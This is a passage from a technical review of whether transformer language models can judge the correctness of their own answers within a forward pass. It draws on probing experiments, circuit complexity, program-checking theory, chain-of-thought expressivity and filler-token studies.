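The network represented the correct sum, but mostly in layers above these heads. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained probes to read the sum from the residual stream at each layer, and the probes became reliable only in the higher layers. The connections the models use for addition were also mainly in those layers. So the check happens before the sum it needs is available. Probes give better evidence of this delay than the logit lens does, because a probe can detect the sum even when it is not yet in the form of a next token.

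In the decisive experiment, they took the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-1.5B from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to the residual stream at layer 1 at the second digit. All the stated sums lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can be wrong. If 5 + 8 is given as 16, the vector from layer 22 presumably contains the model's own prediction of the second digit, 3. Adding it at layer 1 makes this 3 available alongside the written 6 with nearly all the layers still to run. An ordinary forward pass can't do this, because information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one.

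Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall much, so the added vector seems to have supplied missing information without disrupting the existing check. Similar interventions produced large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini and a smaller one in Llama-3.2.

The intervention shows that the existing machinery can use the sum, and that a large part of the failure comes from the sum's late arrival. The probes alone could not show this, because they only identify where the sum is readable, and the model might not have used it even if it had arrived in time.

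It does not prove that 28 layers are too few for both jobs. The added vector has already passed through more than 20 layers and then passes through most of the network again, so the verdict comes after almost 50 layers of computation. There is also no obvious reason for the sum to take so many layers, since there are only 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9 and a network could look up the answer in a few layers. Training rewards a model for having the right digit at the top of the network, with no direct reward for having it sooner. The model may therefore have learned to compute the sum late, and different training could change that.

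Phi-3-Mini offers some support for this view. Probes could partly read the correct sum from its middle layers, and it caught by far the most repeated errors. But Bertolazzi and colleagues also report moderate probe accuracy in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest. Having the sum early is evidently not enough if the checking heads do not use it.

The result may also have limited application to self-assessment. The researchers tested only small models on single-digit addition, and they wrote the faulty solutions themselves. A model that had itself calculated 5 + 8 = 16 would probably get 16 again when it recalculated, so an early copy of its own result would not expose the error. The models added perfectly but checked badly, and the researchers did not test the supposed trade-off by making them produce the sum in an earlier layer to see whether their addition got worse.

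### Whether a model must simulate itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue for the stronger claim that a single forward pass cannot provide introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation. They are writing about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. They think a system needs to simulate itself to find and repair its own faults.

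They begin with a result from the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let f be a procedure that turns any program into another program and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that there is some program e that behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e is the function that program e computes. If f turns a program x into "simulate x for T steps", the theorem supplies a program that simulates its own code for T steps, so self-simulation is possible in principle.

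Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer cannot truly introspect in one pass. They say true introspection requires a system to run a model of itself that contains a model of itself, and so on to any depth. A single pass has a fixed number of layers and lies within TC0, so it cannot repeat a computation for as long as necessary. Chain of thought allows repetition, but they object that it works on written tokens and gives the model no access to the workings of its own weights.

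Counting layers gives a simpler version of the argument. A model that simulated all of its L layers one after another would need L layers for the simulation and j more to evaluate the result. The total, L + j, is more than the L layers available unless j is zero. So if introspection meant simulating the whole pass layer by layer, no model could do this within that pass.

The appeal to TC0 adds little to this. Simulating a 60-layer pass would take 60 + j layers by the same count, which is still a constant. The lemma of He and colleagues on repeated runs shows that constant-depth circuits can perform any fixed number of nested simulations. TC0 is a barrier only if the nesting has to grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues' construction does not require that because it limits the simulation to T steps.

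A more basic problem is that monitoring one property does not require a simulation of the whole system. A fuel gauge reports how much petrol is in the tank without modelling the engine. Likewise, self-assessment needs only one number, the probability that the answer is correct. A linear probe computes it from a vector h of activations as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds the learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, this takes one step of multiplication, 12 levels of pairwise addition, one step to add b and one for σ. That makes 15 steps in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' way of counting, compared with 169 for a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B. Nothing in the formula represents the rest of the network. The estimate may still be poor, but whether it is depends on what h contains, and the impossibility argument has no bearing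 on that.

Zhang and colleagues accept that partial self-knowledge exists. They cite Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features that distinguish people and things a model knows from ones it doesn't. Changing these features changed how often the model made things up. Experiments that plant concepts in a model's activations also suggest that models have limited access to their internal states. Zhang and colleagues call such abilities "quasi-introspection" and warn that a partial self-model has blind spots. Those blind spots are a serious concern for a system that rewrites itself, but a reliable estimate of one property would be enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust.

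Some questions about oneself require a kind of simulation. If a user asks a model whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel, the model has to solve the riddle and then inspect the first letter. But it needs to run only the part of the computation that produces the answer, which takes *a* layers. Inspecting the letter takes *j* more, so the condition is again *a* + *j* ≤ *L*. Whether the judgement fits into the forward pass depends largely on how many layers judging takes.

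## The view that judging an answer needs little extra depth

There are three arguments that judging an answer takes few layers beyond those needed to produce it. A model could do both in parallel, checking an answer could require much less depth than finding it, and large models may have layers to spare. Only a few researchers make any of these points about language models. Most of the evidence comes from measurements of what individual layers contribute and from the theory of program checking, which computer scientists developed from the 1980s on to catch software errors.

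### Answering and judging side by side

The condition a + j ≤ L assumes that the judge starts only when the answer is ready. A judge that does not read the answer can start from the input instead. The model then needs only as many layers as the longer of the two jobs:

max(a, j) ≤ L

In the 40-layer example, the answer to the harder question settles at layer 38 and the judge needs eight layers. Both now fit, because the depth required is the larger of the two numbers, 38.

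A judge can also start from an intermediate result that the model has computed by layer p. The condition becomes

max(a, p + j) ≤ L

With the same numbers, the judgement fits as long as p is at most 32. It could use anything the model has computed by then, such as whether the model recognises the person in the question. Probes find signs of correctness in middle layers, which suggests that useful information is often available early enough.

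Transformers are well suited to parallel work because unrelated computations can use different directions of the same residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what the layers above it added, but affected the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The upper layers run one after another, but they depend so little on each other that much of their work is effectively parallel.

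Csordás and colleagues infer that the residual stream must hold everything these layers need at the same time, so its width may be a bottleneck. A judge that runs in parallel with the answer would add to that load, because it saves layers but uses neurons and dimensions that the answer could have used. So if a model's answers got worse after someone added a judge, the cause could be too little width rather than too little depth.

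A judge that starts early can detect that a question is difficult, but it also misses later computation, including any errors in the last few layers. If the model samples its token from the final probabilities, no judge in the same pass has access to which token was chosen, because sampling happens after the last layer. The judge can only estimate how likely a sampled token is to be right.

### Checking by recomputing

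Suppose a circuit of depth D computes the right answer f(x) to a question x. To check a proposed answer y, another circuit can compute f(x) and compare it with y bit by bit. The formula (u AND v) OR (NOT u AND NOT v) tests whether two bits u and v agree and takes depth 3, and one more AND gate tests whether all the bits agree. Checking therefore takes depth D + 4. If D is constant, so is D + 4, so TC0 circuits can check the answer to any problem they can solve.

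Recomputing an answer is useful for checking someone else's work, but a model that recomputes its own answer tends to repeat the same error. Rubinfeld (1996), in *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel*, rules out this kind of check by requiring a checker to be "quantifiably different" from any program that solves the problem. The checker must either take less parallel time than the fastest possible program, by a factor that grows with the input, or take the same time with far fewer processors. It therefore can't be a copy of the program with the same bugs.

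Some evidence suggests that language models are poor judges of their own answers for this reason. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), small open models chose among several candidate solutions to maths problems by picking the one to whose text they assigned the highest probability. In most cases, a model's accuracy improved most when a different model did the picking. However, the experiment tests only first-order confidence, since none of the models evaluated the solutions in a separate step.

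### Checkers shallower than any solver

Rubinfeld's checkers get around the problem by running the program on other inputs. A checker for a function f receives a program P and an input x, and has to meet two conditions:

- If P(x) is wrong, the checker outputs FAIL with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs PASS with probability at least 1 − α.

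If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is acceptable.

To check P's answer for the parity of a 100-bit string with 37 ones, the checker runs P on ten random shufflings of the string, which should all give the same answer as the original. It also builds strings with every number of ones from 0 to 100, for which it has the right answers, and runs P on ten shufflings of each.

Suppose P gets the original string wrong. If P is right on at least half of all strings with 37 ones, each shuffling of the original has at least an even chance of producing an answer that contradicts the first. If P is wrong on more than half of them, each test string with 37 ones has at least an even chance of revealing an error. In both cases, the checker misses the problem with a probability of at most 1/1024. The checker never counts the 1s in the original string. It runs P about 1,000 times, but all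 the runs can happen at once.

Parity is already in TC0, so a transformer has little to gain from this example. Rubinfeld also found fast checkers for P-complete problems, the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe need many sequential steps. One such problem is evaluating a straight-line program, a list of assignments without loops. A constant-depth checker is enough if the program sets each variable only once.

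Linear programming, which means maximising a quantity under linear constraints, is also P-complete. Rubinfeld's checker for it takes logarithmic time and two runs of the program P. Suppose P outputs 3 as the largest value of x + y, given that 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5. The point x = 1, y = 2 meets both constraints and gives 3. To show that no other point gives a larger value, the checker runs P on a related problem, called the dual, whose solution here is to take a third of each constraint. Adding these thirds gives x + y ≤ 3. Finding the two solutions may take many steps, but confirming that they match takes only a little arithmetic.

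In *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (2008) extended this from single problems to whole classes. If a problem is at least as hard as everything in NC1, and randomised circuits of depth (log n)^i can solve it, then it has a checker of depth (log n)^(i−1). For example, such a problem can be checked in constant depth if it can be solved in logarithmic depth. They also gave constant-depth checkers for the determinant and rank of a matrix.

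Many of these checkers disguise the real input. *From Secrecy to Soundness*, by Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, describes the usual method, in which the checker runs the program on the disguised input and on a random input whose answer it already has. Both inputs look equally random, so a program can't do well on one kind and badly on the other.

The method works for the word problem of A5, which asks for the combined result of a long list of rearrangements of five cups. The scrambling that He and colleagues used to prove the task hard also disguises the list, because it turns any list into a random one whose answer reveals the answer to the original. To make a random list with a known answer, the checker picks a random sequence of arrangements and writes down the rearrangement that leads from each one to the next.

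Let q be the share of random lists that P gets right. If P is wrong on the original list, the error goes undetected only if P passes the test, which has probability q, and also fails on the disguised list, which has probability 1 − q. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4. Five such pairs of runs reduce this bound to 1/1024.

None of these runs has to wait for another, so the total depth is that of one run plus a few steps for the comparison. This makes j very small in the layer budget, but the computation is as wide as 11 copies of the program. A single forward pass has no room for 11 copies of the model, so the method suits a system that runs a model on several versions of a question and compares the answers.

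The method also requires a question that can be disguised well, and most ordinary questions can't be. For example, a model that has learned something false about a singer's marriage will probably give the same wrong answer to every rephrasing of "Who is the singer married to?"

### From a checker to a solver

The low depths in these theorems do not count the runs of the program. Without those runs, exact checking is often as hard as solving the problem.

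Suppose a circuit of depth d takes a question and a proposed answer, and outputs 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each question has one right answer and that the number M of possible answers is at most polynomial in the length of the question. The following steps turn the checker into a solver:

1. Make M copies of the checker and build a different possible answer into each.
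2. Give the question to all the copies at once. At depth d, exactly one of them outputs 1.
3. For each bit of the answer, add an OR gate that collects the outputs of all copies whose built-in answer has a 1 at that place.

The solver has depth d + 1 and polynomial size. Together with checking by recomputing, this gives

depth of solving − 1 ≤ depth of checking ≤ depth of solving + 4

The word problem of A5 has 60 possible answers. If an exact checker of constant depth worked without running another program, running it on all 60 answers in parallel would give a solver of constant depth, and TC0 would equal NC1. Similarly, if a model can check each option of a four-way multiple-choice question in eight layers, a model four times as wide can check all four at once and answer the question in about eight layers. For a yes-or-no question, checking the answer "yes" is the same task as answering.

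*A Verifier Hierarchy* (Kaptein, 2025) uses the same construction for machines that try candidates one after another. If a checker takes time g and receives a hint of b bits, a solver can try every hint in about 2^b × g time. Each bit of the hint can therefore at most halve the work, up to constant factors. One arrangement of the cups takes six bits to write down, so checking it could be up to about 64 times as fast as finding it. A parallel circuit tries all the hints at once, so the advantage in depth disappears.

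The derivation assumes that width can grow as needed, which is reasonable in circuit theory but not in a real model. Suppose a model is asked which three-digit number has the square 88,209. Checking 297 takes one multiplication. To find it in the same number of layers by trying every candidate, the model would need room for 900 multiplications at once. To find a one-token answer this way from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would need 100,000 copies of the checker. A model of fixed width may therefore check some short answers in fewer layers than it needs to find them.

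### Written steps are easier to check

The construction doesn't work for long answers because there are too many possible answers to try. If the answer is a list of n arrangements of the cups, there are 60^n possible lists, and no circuit of polynomial size can try them all.

Given the two instructions from the cup example, a solver that writes down each arrangement produces A B C D E, then C A B D E, then C A E B D. A checker only has to confirm that each instruction turns one arrangement into the next, because if the first arrangement and every step are correct, the last arrangement is too. In Rubinfeld's scheme, separate processors check all the steps at once, without running the program again. If the solver gives only C A E B D, the checker has to recover the missing arrangements by running the program on every shorter version of the instruction list.

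*Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) shows that running products serve as a constant-depth proof for any finite group, including A5. It also restates an older, more general result that a constant-depth circuit can check a Turing machine's computation if given the machine's complete state after every step. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, changes only a few symbols near its reading head at each step, so the circuit can check every pair of consecutive states at once. The circuit has polynomial size if the computation takes polynomial time.

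In principle, then, constant depth is enough to check a written record of any feasible computation, even for a P-complete problem, as long as the record includes every step. If the record leaves out nine of every ten steps, the checker has to carry out ten steps for each line it reads.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* applies this to language models by treating a reasoning problem as a search for a path through a directed graph. Finding a path can be much harder than checking one. A TC0 circuit can check a proposed path because it only has to look up whether each step follows an existing connection.

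Writing out steps usually takes many tokens, but a model can sometimes produce a list of them in a single pass. The transformers that He and colleagues trained on A5 computed the running product at every position at once, and a model with eight layers could follow about 110 elements. Two more layers might be enough to check the results. In the first, each position would compare its product with its neighbour's, and in the second, the last position would collect any mismatches. Based on how the span grew with depth, a model that answered in six layers and checked in two would follow about 64 elements. That is about 40% fewer, a much smaller loss than if judging took half the layers. He and colleagues did not train such a model, so whether it would learn the check is unknown.

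*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests the idea on written solutions to very difficult maths problems. Three models marked each step of their own solutions as right or wrong, and human experts did the same. For each response, the researchers compared the share of steps that were right with the share on which the model and the experts agreed. The rate of agreement was consistently higher, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

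A higher rate of agreement with the experts shows that a model detects some errors, but not that checking is easy. A model that marked every step as right would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it got right, so its rate of agreement would equal its rate of correct steps. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 steps right, then flags ten of its 30 errors and four of the correct steps. It agrees with the experts on 76 steps, although it missed two thirds of the errors. The experiment also did not measure how many layers the model used to produce or check the steps.

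### Exact checking and estimating

A model assessing itself only has to estimate the probability that its answer is right, while a checker has to decide whether it is. The table compares three ways of judging the 100 answers from the earlier example, in which the model gets 76 of 80 easier questions right and 10 of 20 harder ones.

| Judge | Confidence | ECE (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
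| Base rate only | 0.86 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question only | 0.95 if easier, 0.5 if harder | 0 | 0.80 |
| Exact checker | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1 |

All three are perfectly calibrated on these answers. The base rate needs no computation but, like the confidence head that always gave 0.7, is useless for identifying errors. A judge that sorts questions by difficulty identifies them much better without using the answers. It could run in parallel with answering and would need only enough depth to recognise harder questions.

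However, this judge gives the same confidence to every answer to a given question, so its scores don't show which ten of the 20 harder questions the model got wrong. If an estimator always scored the right answer above every other answer to the same question, a solver could use the construction from the previous section again, scoring all candidates at once and picking the highest, with constant extra depth. The lower limit on depth therefore applies to telling right answers from wrong ones within a single question. An AUROC calculated over many questions mixes this ability with the much easier one of recognising hard questions. To separate them, an experimenter could sample several answers to each question and calculate the AUROC within each question.

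An estimator may also need little depth because it has to judge only its own model's answers. The eight-layer A5 model is usually right on lists of up to about 110 elements and fails on much longer ones. An estimator could therefore get most verdicts right by counting the elements, which takes constant depth but doesn't determine which arrangement is correct. If it were given a wrong answer to a short list, it would assign that answer high confidence.

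Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, compare methods that sometimes give wrong answers with methods that sometimes output "don't know" but are never wrong. For problems in P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time, they prove that the two kinds of method are equally hard to obtain with NC1 circuits. If such circuits can solve all of P on average with occasional errors, they can also do so with no errors and occasional failures to answer.

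The theorem suggests that recognising one's errors need not take a different order of depth. But it applies to a whole class of problems, so it does not guarantee that a particular solver can recognise its own errors with little extra depth. NC1 also allows logarithmic depth to grow by any constant factor, and in a real model a factor of two would be the difference between 40 layers and 80.

### Layers to spare

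The argument from spare depth starts from the finding that the upper half of a large model's layers mostly refines next-token probabilities. Csordás and colleagues think this is wasteful, because most practical uses depend only on the few most probable tokens. If refinement takes up half the layers and adds little, the model could use some of those layers to judge its answer.

They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each layer of the larger model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. They conclude that the larger model does the same kind of computation in smaller steps. If so, a model might be able to compute the answer in fewer, larger steps and use the remaining layers to judge it.

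Smaller steps seem useful, though. In the same study, deeper models scored better on benchmarks across 132 open models, even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of size. Small models trained from scratch on maths problems did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, so some models may use layers that look spare in others.

Other researchers summarise how a model uses its depth in a single number. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how similar the residual stream is after different layers and calculate

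D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k = 1, …, L − 1

Here ρ(k) is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between layers that are k apart. D ranges from 1, when the states after different layers are all the same, to the number of layers, when they have nothing in common. For the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which have 32 to 64 layers, D was between 1.15 and 2.30.

It would be easy to conclude that these models need only about two layers. Gahtan and colleagues warn against this, because the residual stream is a running total and changes slowly whatever the layers do. Suppose that every layer adds something of the same size that is unrelated to everything before it. After layer 30 the stream contains 30 such additions, and after layer 40 it contains the same 30 and ten more. The similarity between the two is 30/40, and between any layers l and m, with l below m, it is l/m.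 Entering these values into the formula gives

D = 2L / (L + 1)

Even if every layer contributed something completely new, a 40-layer model would have an effective depth of 1.95, and adding more layers would never bring it to 2.

Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20% to 44% lower than this formula predicts. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to similarities between what different layers add. But they also found nearly the same effective depth in networks with random weights as in trained ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, D divided by the number of layers was 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights. In OLMo-2 13B, it was 0.029 in both cases. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its low score can't mean that it has learned to do without most of its layers.

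The same caution applies to Csordás and colleagues' measurement showing that upper layers add little relative to the size of the residual stream. They point out that the stream grows from layer to layer, so later additions tend to be relatively smaller. But growth alone would not explain why the relative contributions drop sharply near the middle of the network. Their layer-skipping experiments, in which the upper layers did matter for the prediction, are better evidence because they test a layer's effect rather than the size of its contribution.

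Removing layers is a more direct test of whether a model can spare them. Gahtan and colleagues cite pruning studies that report removing 25% to 50% of the layers. Csordás and colleagues note that in one of these studies, a model that lost half its layers did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but not on mathematics. The number of layers a model can spare for judging therefore seems to depend on the question it is answering.

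## The view that later tokens supply the missing steps

The number of spare layers matters much less if the model judges its answer after writing it. The condition a + j ≤ L applies to a single forward pass. A written answer enters the bottom of the network as the next input, and a new pass begins with all L layers. The condition then splits in two:

a ≤ L and j ≤ L

In the 40-layer example, answering and judging the harder question together take 46 layers, which is more than one pass has but fewer than the 80 in two passes. If a model with L layers writes T tokens before its verdict, it runs T + 1 passes, so its longest chain of steps goes through (T + 1) × L layers. For the 40-layer model, writing 100 tokens makes that 4,040 layers.

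Support for this view comes from research on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Nearly all of that research is about finding answers, so applying it to self-assessment is an inference. He et al. come closest to making that inference, in a short discussion of models that grade written reasoning.

### How much computing power written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering.

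| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | at most what a computer can do with about log n bits of memory |
| about n | everything a finite-state machine can do, including the word problem of A5 |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

These results follow from a comparison with Turing machines. Let TIME(t) be the problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve with about t written tokens. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

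TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer simulate the machine, one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved along the tape. Before the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position and looks for the last symbol written there.

Attention computes averages instead of sums, so it can produce different values for the same cell. If the head moves right, right and left, it is in cell 1 after the first and third moves, but the average move is 1 after the first and 1/3 after the third. The transformer therefore stores the average together with 1 divided by the number of moves, which gives the pairs (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). These pairs point in the same direction, so rescaling them to the same length makes them equal, and attention can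 match them.

The square on the right-hand side comes from attention. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a Turing machine simulating the transformer does more work with each step.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, even if each gate needs the output of the one before it. They also trained small transformers to compose permutations, square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without them the models needed many layers or failed.

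More steps continue to help beyond this point. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, some problems are solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with about r(n). For example, n^1.01 steps can solve problems that no fixed multiple of n steps can. Unlike the claim that written steps are necessary for A5, this theorem does not assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. It rests on the classical proof that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

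Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that a chain of only log n steps would help solve, and for a text of 100,000 tokens log₂ n is about 17. But their theory describes what happens as inputs grow, not what a particular model can do with a given text. In a 40-layer model, writing 17 tokens raises the limit on sequential layers from 40 to 720, which could easily be enough for a check that didn't fit before. The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

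### What one pass can read from a finished chain

Once a model has finished reasoning, it needs one more pass to produce the first token of its answer, and this pass is as shallow as any other. From this He and colleagues derive their Locality theorem:

accuracy of the model ≤ best accuracy of a shallow circuit that reads the question and the finished chain

Any serial work the answer needs must therefore be in the chain. A verdict that the model gives immediately afterwards also comes from a single pass, so it can reflect only what a shallow circuit could compute from the question, the chain and the answer.

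He and colleagues apply this to process reward models, which grade reasoning step by step. One pass is enough to grade a chain that writes out every step, but not to redo serial work that the chain leaves out.

To test how much the answer depends on the chain, the researchers took the running products that small transformers had written for the A5 task and replaced them with filler, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

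They then did the same with four open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced it with filler and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 69 on the 2025 problems.

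Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it did, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. In the last pass, the models apparently just find the sentence that states the answer. A judge in the same position could probably notice that a chain contains two different answers or that a calculation at the end failed to confirm the result. It would have to write more tokens to perform a serial check that the chain does not contain.

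The losses show how much these models rely on their chains, but the models may rely on them more than the problems require. When He and colleagues described the A5 task in words, Qwen3 models without a chain scored at most 3%, even with only four rotations to follow. They did equally badly on the clock-face task, which a shallow circuit can solve. So when these models fail without a chain, that doesn't prove the task needs many serial steps.

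Training also limits how well models use a chain. Some of the small transformers were trained to write only every k-th running product, so each pass had to combine k elements. None of them ever did better than guessing. Four-layer models could combine about 30 elements in one pass when they had a training target at every position, so limited depth can hardly be the reason.

### Extra tokens without written results

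Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, do not add serial steps the way written reasoning does. Their content is fixed in advance, so the network can process them all in the same pass, without finishing one position before starting the next.

| 40-layer model | Extra positions | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 40 |
| 100 filler tokens | 100 | 40 |
| 100 written reasoning tokens | 100 | 4,040 |

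Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer stays in TC0 even with a polynomial number of filler tokens. The extra width can still help it solve problems within TC0. They tested this on the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item has several digits, the digits in each place are added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the digits of the last three items add up to 10 in both places, so the answer is yes.

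With filler, the model can use each dot to add one pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. The final position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. A four-layer transformer learned to solve the task perfectly this way, while versions without filler failed on longer lists even with five times as many training steps.

Training the model to use the dots was difficult. It learned to do so only when its training data included written reasoning that split the task into independent sums. Training on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results did not have this effect, although ordinary reasoning often has this form.

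Filler tokens could in principle help a judge that can do many small checks at once. To find the three-digit number whose square is 88,209, a model could test a different candidate at each of 900 positions. It could also check the steps of a long solution in parallel. Filler can't help with a check whose steps depend on one another.

### Filler and repeated questions in large models

Older commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that some recent models do. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately. It got 51% when the prompt contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Dots, meaningless Latin text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well.

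When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6%. Filler provided about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning, which fits the idea that width can replace only a small part of the missing depth. Greenblatt notes that the gains may come entirely from arithmetic.

Greenblatt describes the effect as "(very basic) meta-cognition", because the model uses extra space without writing anything down. That is closer to control than to monitoring, since the model doesn't judge anything. Greenblatt also suggests trying filler on questions such as whether a piece of code is correct, which would be a better test of self-assessment.

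The benefit varies widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and multiplications of four-digit numbers. The table shows accuracy for five of them, without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
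|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Repeating the question seems to be more reliable than adding filler. In Greenblatt's arithmetic tests, ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 68%, while filler lowered it to 32%. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 47 wins and no losses for repetition in 70 tests across models from four developers.

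That paper attributes the effect to the order in which a transformer reads. A token in the prompt can't use anything that comes after it. Repeating the prompt lets every token in the second copy use the whole first copy, although, like filler, it adds no serial depth.

A similar problem affects self-assessment. The model processes the question before the answer exists, so nothing it stores at those positions can reflect how well the answer fits. Repeating the question after the answer would let the model process the question with access to the answer. None of these experiments tested this.

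### What happens at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for intermediate results at the filler positions of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens, they found the first number in the early filler positions, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

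To test whether the model uses these results, the researchers gave it pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts. They copied the stored states at the filler positions from the first question into the second. On average, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

They also compared filler with written reasoning on chains of simple equations, where 25 dots and a written derivation could carry the same intermediate values. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The comparison covers one task and is mostly visual, but it matches the theory that filler spreads a single pass over more positions without starting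 a new one.

Yet filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations, whose steps depend on one another, from 31% to 61%. So filler can help even with a serial task if the task fits into the available layers. The extra positions may let a model make better use of the same number of layers.

An improvement in accuracy from filler tokens is not enough to show that a model is calculating at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked these positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, which prevented them from processing the question. In multiplication without worked examples, the filler still improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention.

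### How much models do without writing

The amount of reasoning that models can do in one pass is growing. Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the arithmetic problems where Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% without filler. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect.

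One such change would be to run the same layers several times for each token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that OpenAI's Astra uses this design. If the reports are correct, we can no longer infer from the number of layers in a model how many steps it can take before it writes a token.

A model that reasons better without writing out its steps would also be better at judging answers in a single pass. But it could then attempt harder answers, which may be harder to judge, so the gap between its answering and its judging would not necessarily narrow.

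### What a later judge costs and what it can use

If a model judges its answer in later tokens, answering and judging compete for tokens, time and money instead of layers. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, adding a 200-token check to a 20-token answer makes the user wait 4.4 seconds instead of 0.4. More hardware can't remove the wait, because each token depends on the ones before it. Filler in the prompt adds less delay, because the model processes it in parallel.

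When the number of tokens is fixed, judging can again make answers worse. He and colleagues kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems and made the model answer from that part.

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Chains that already state the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

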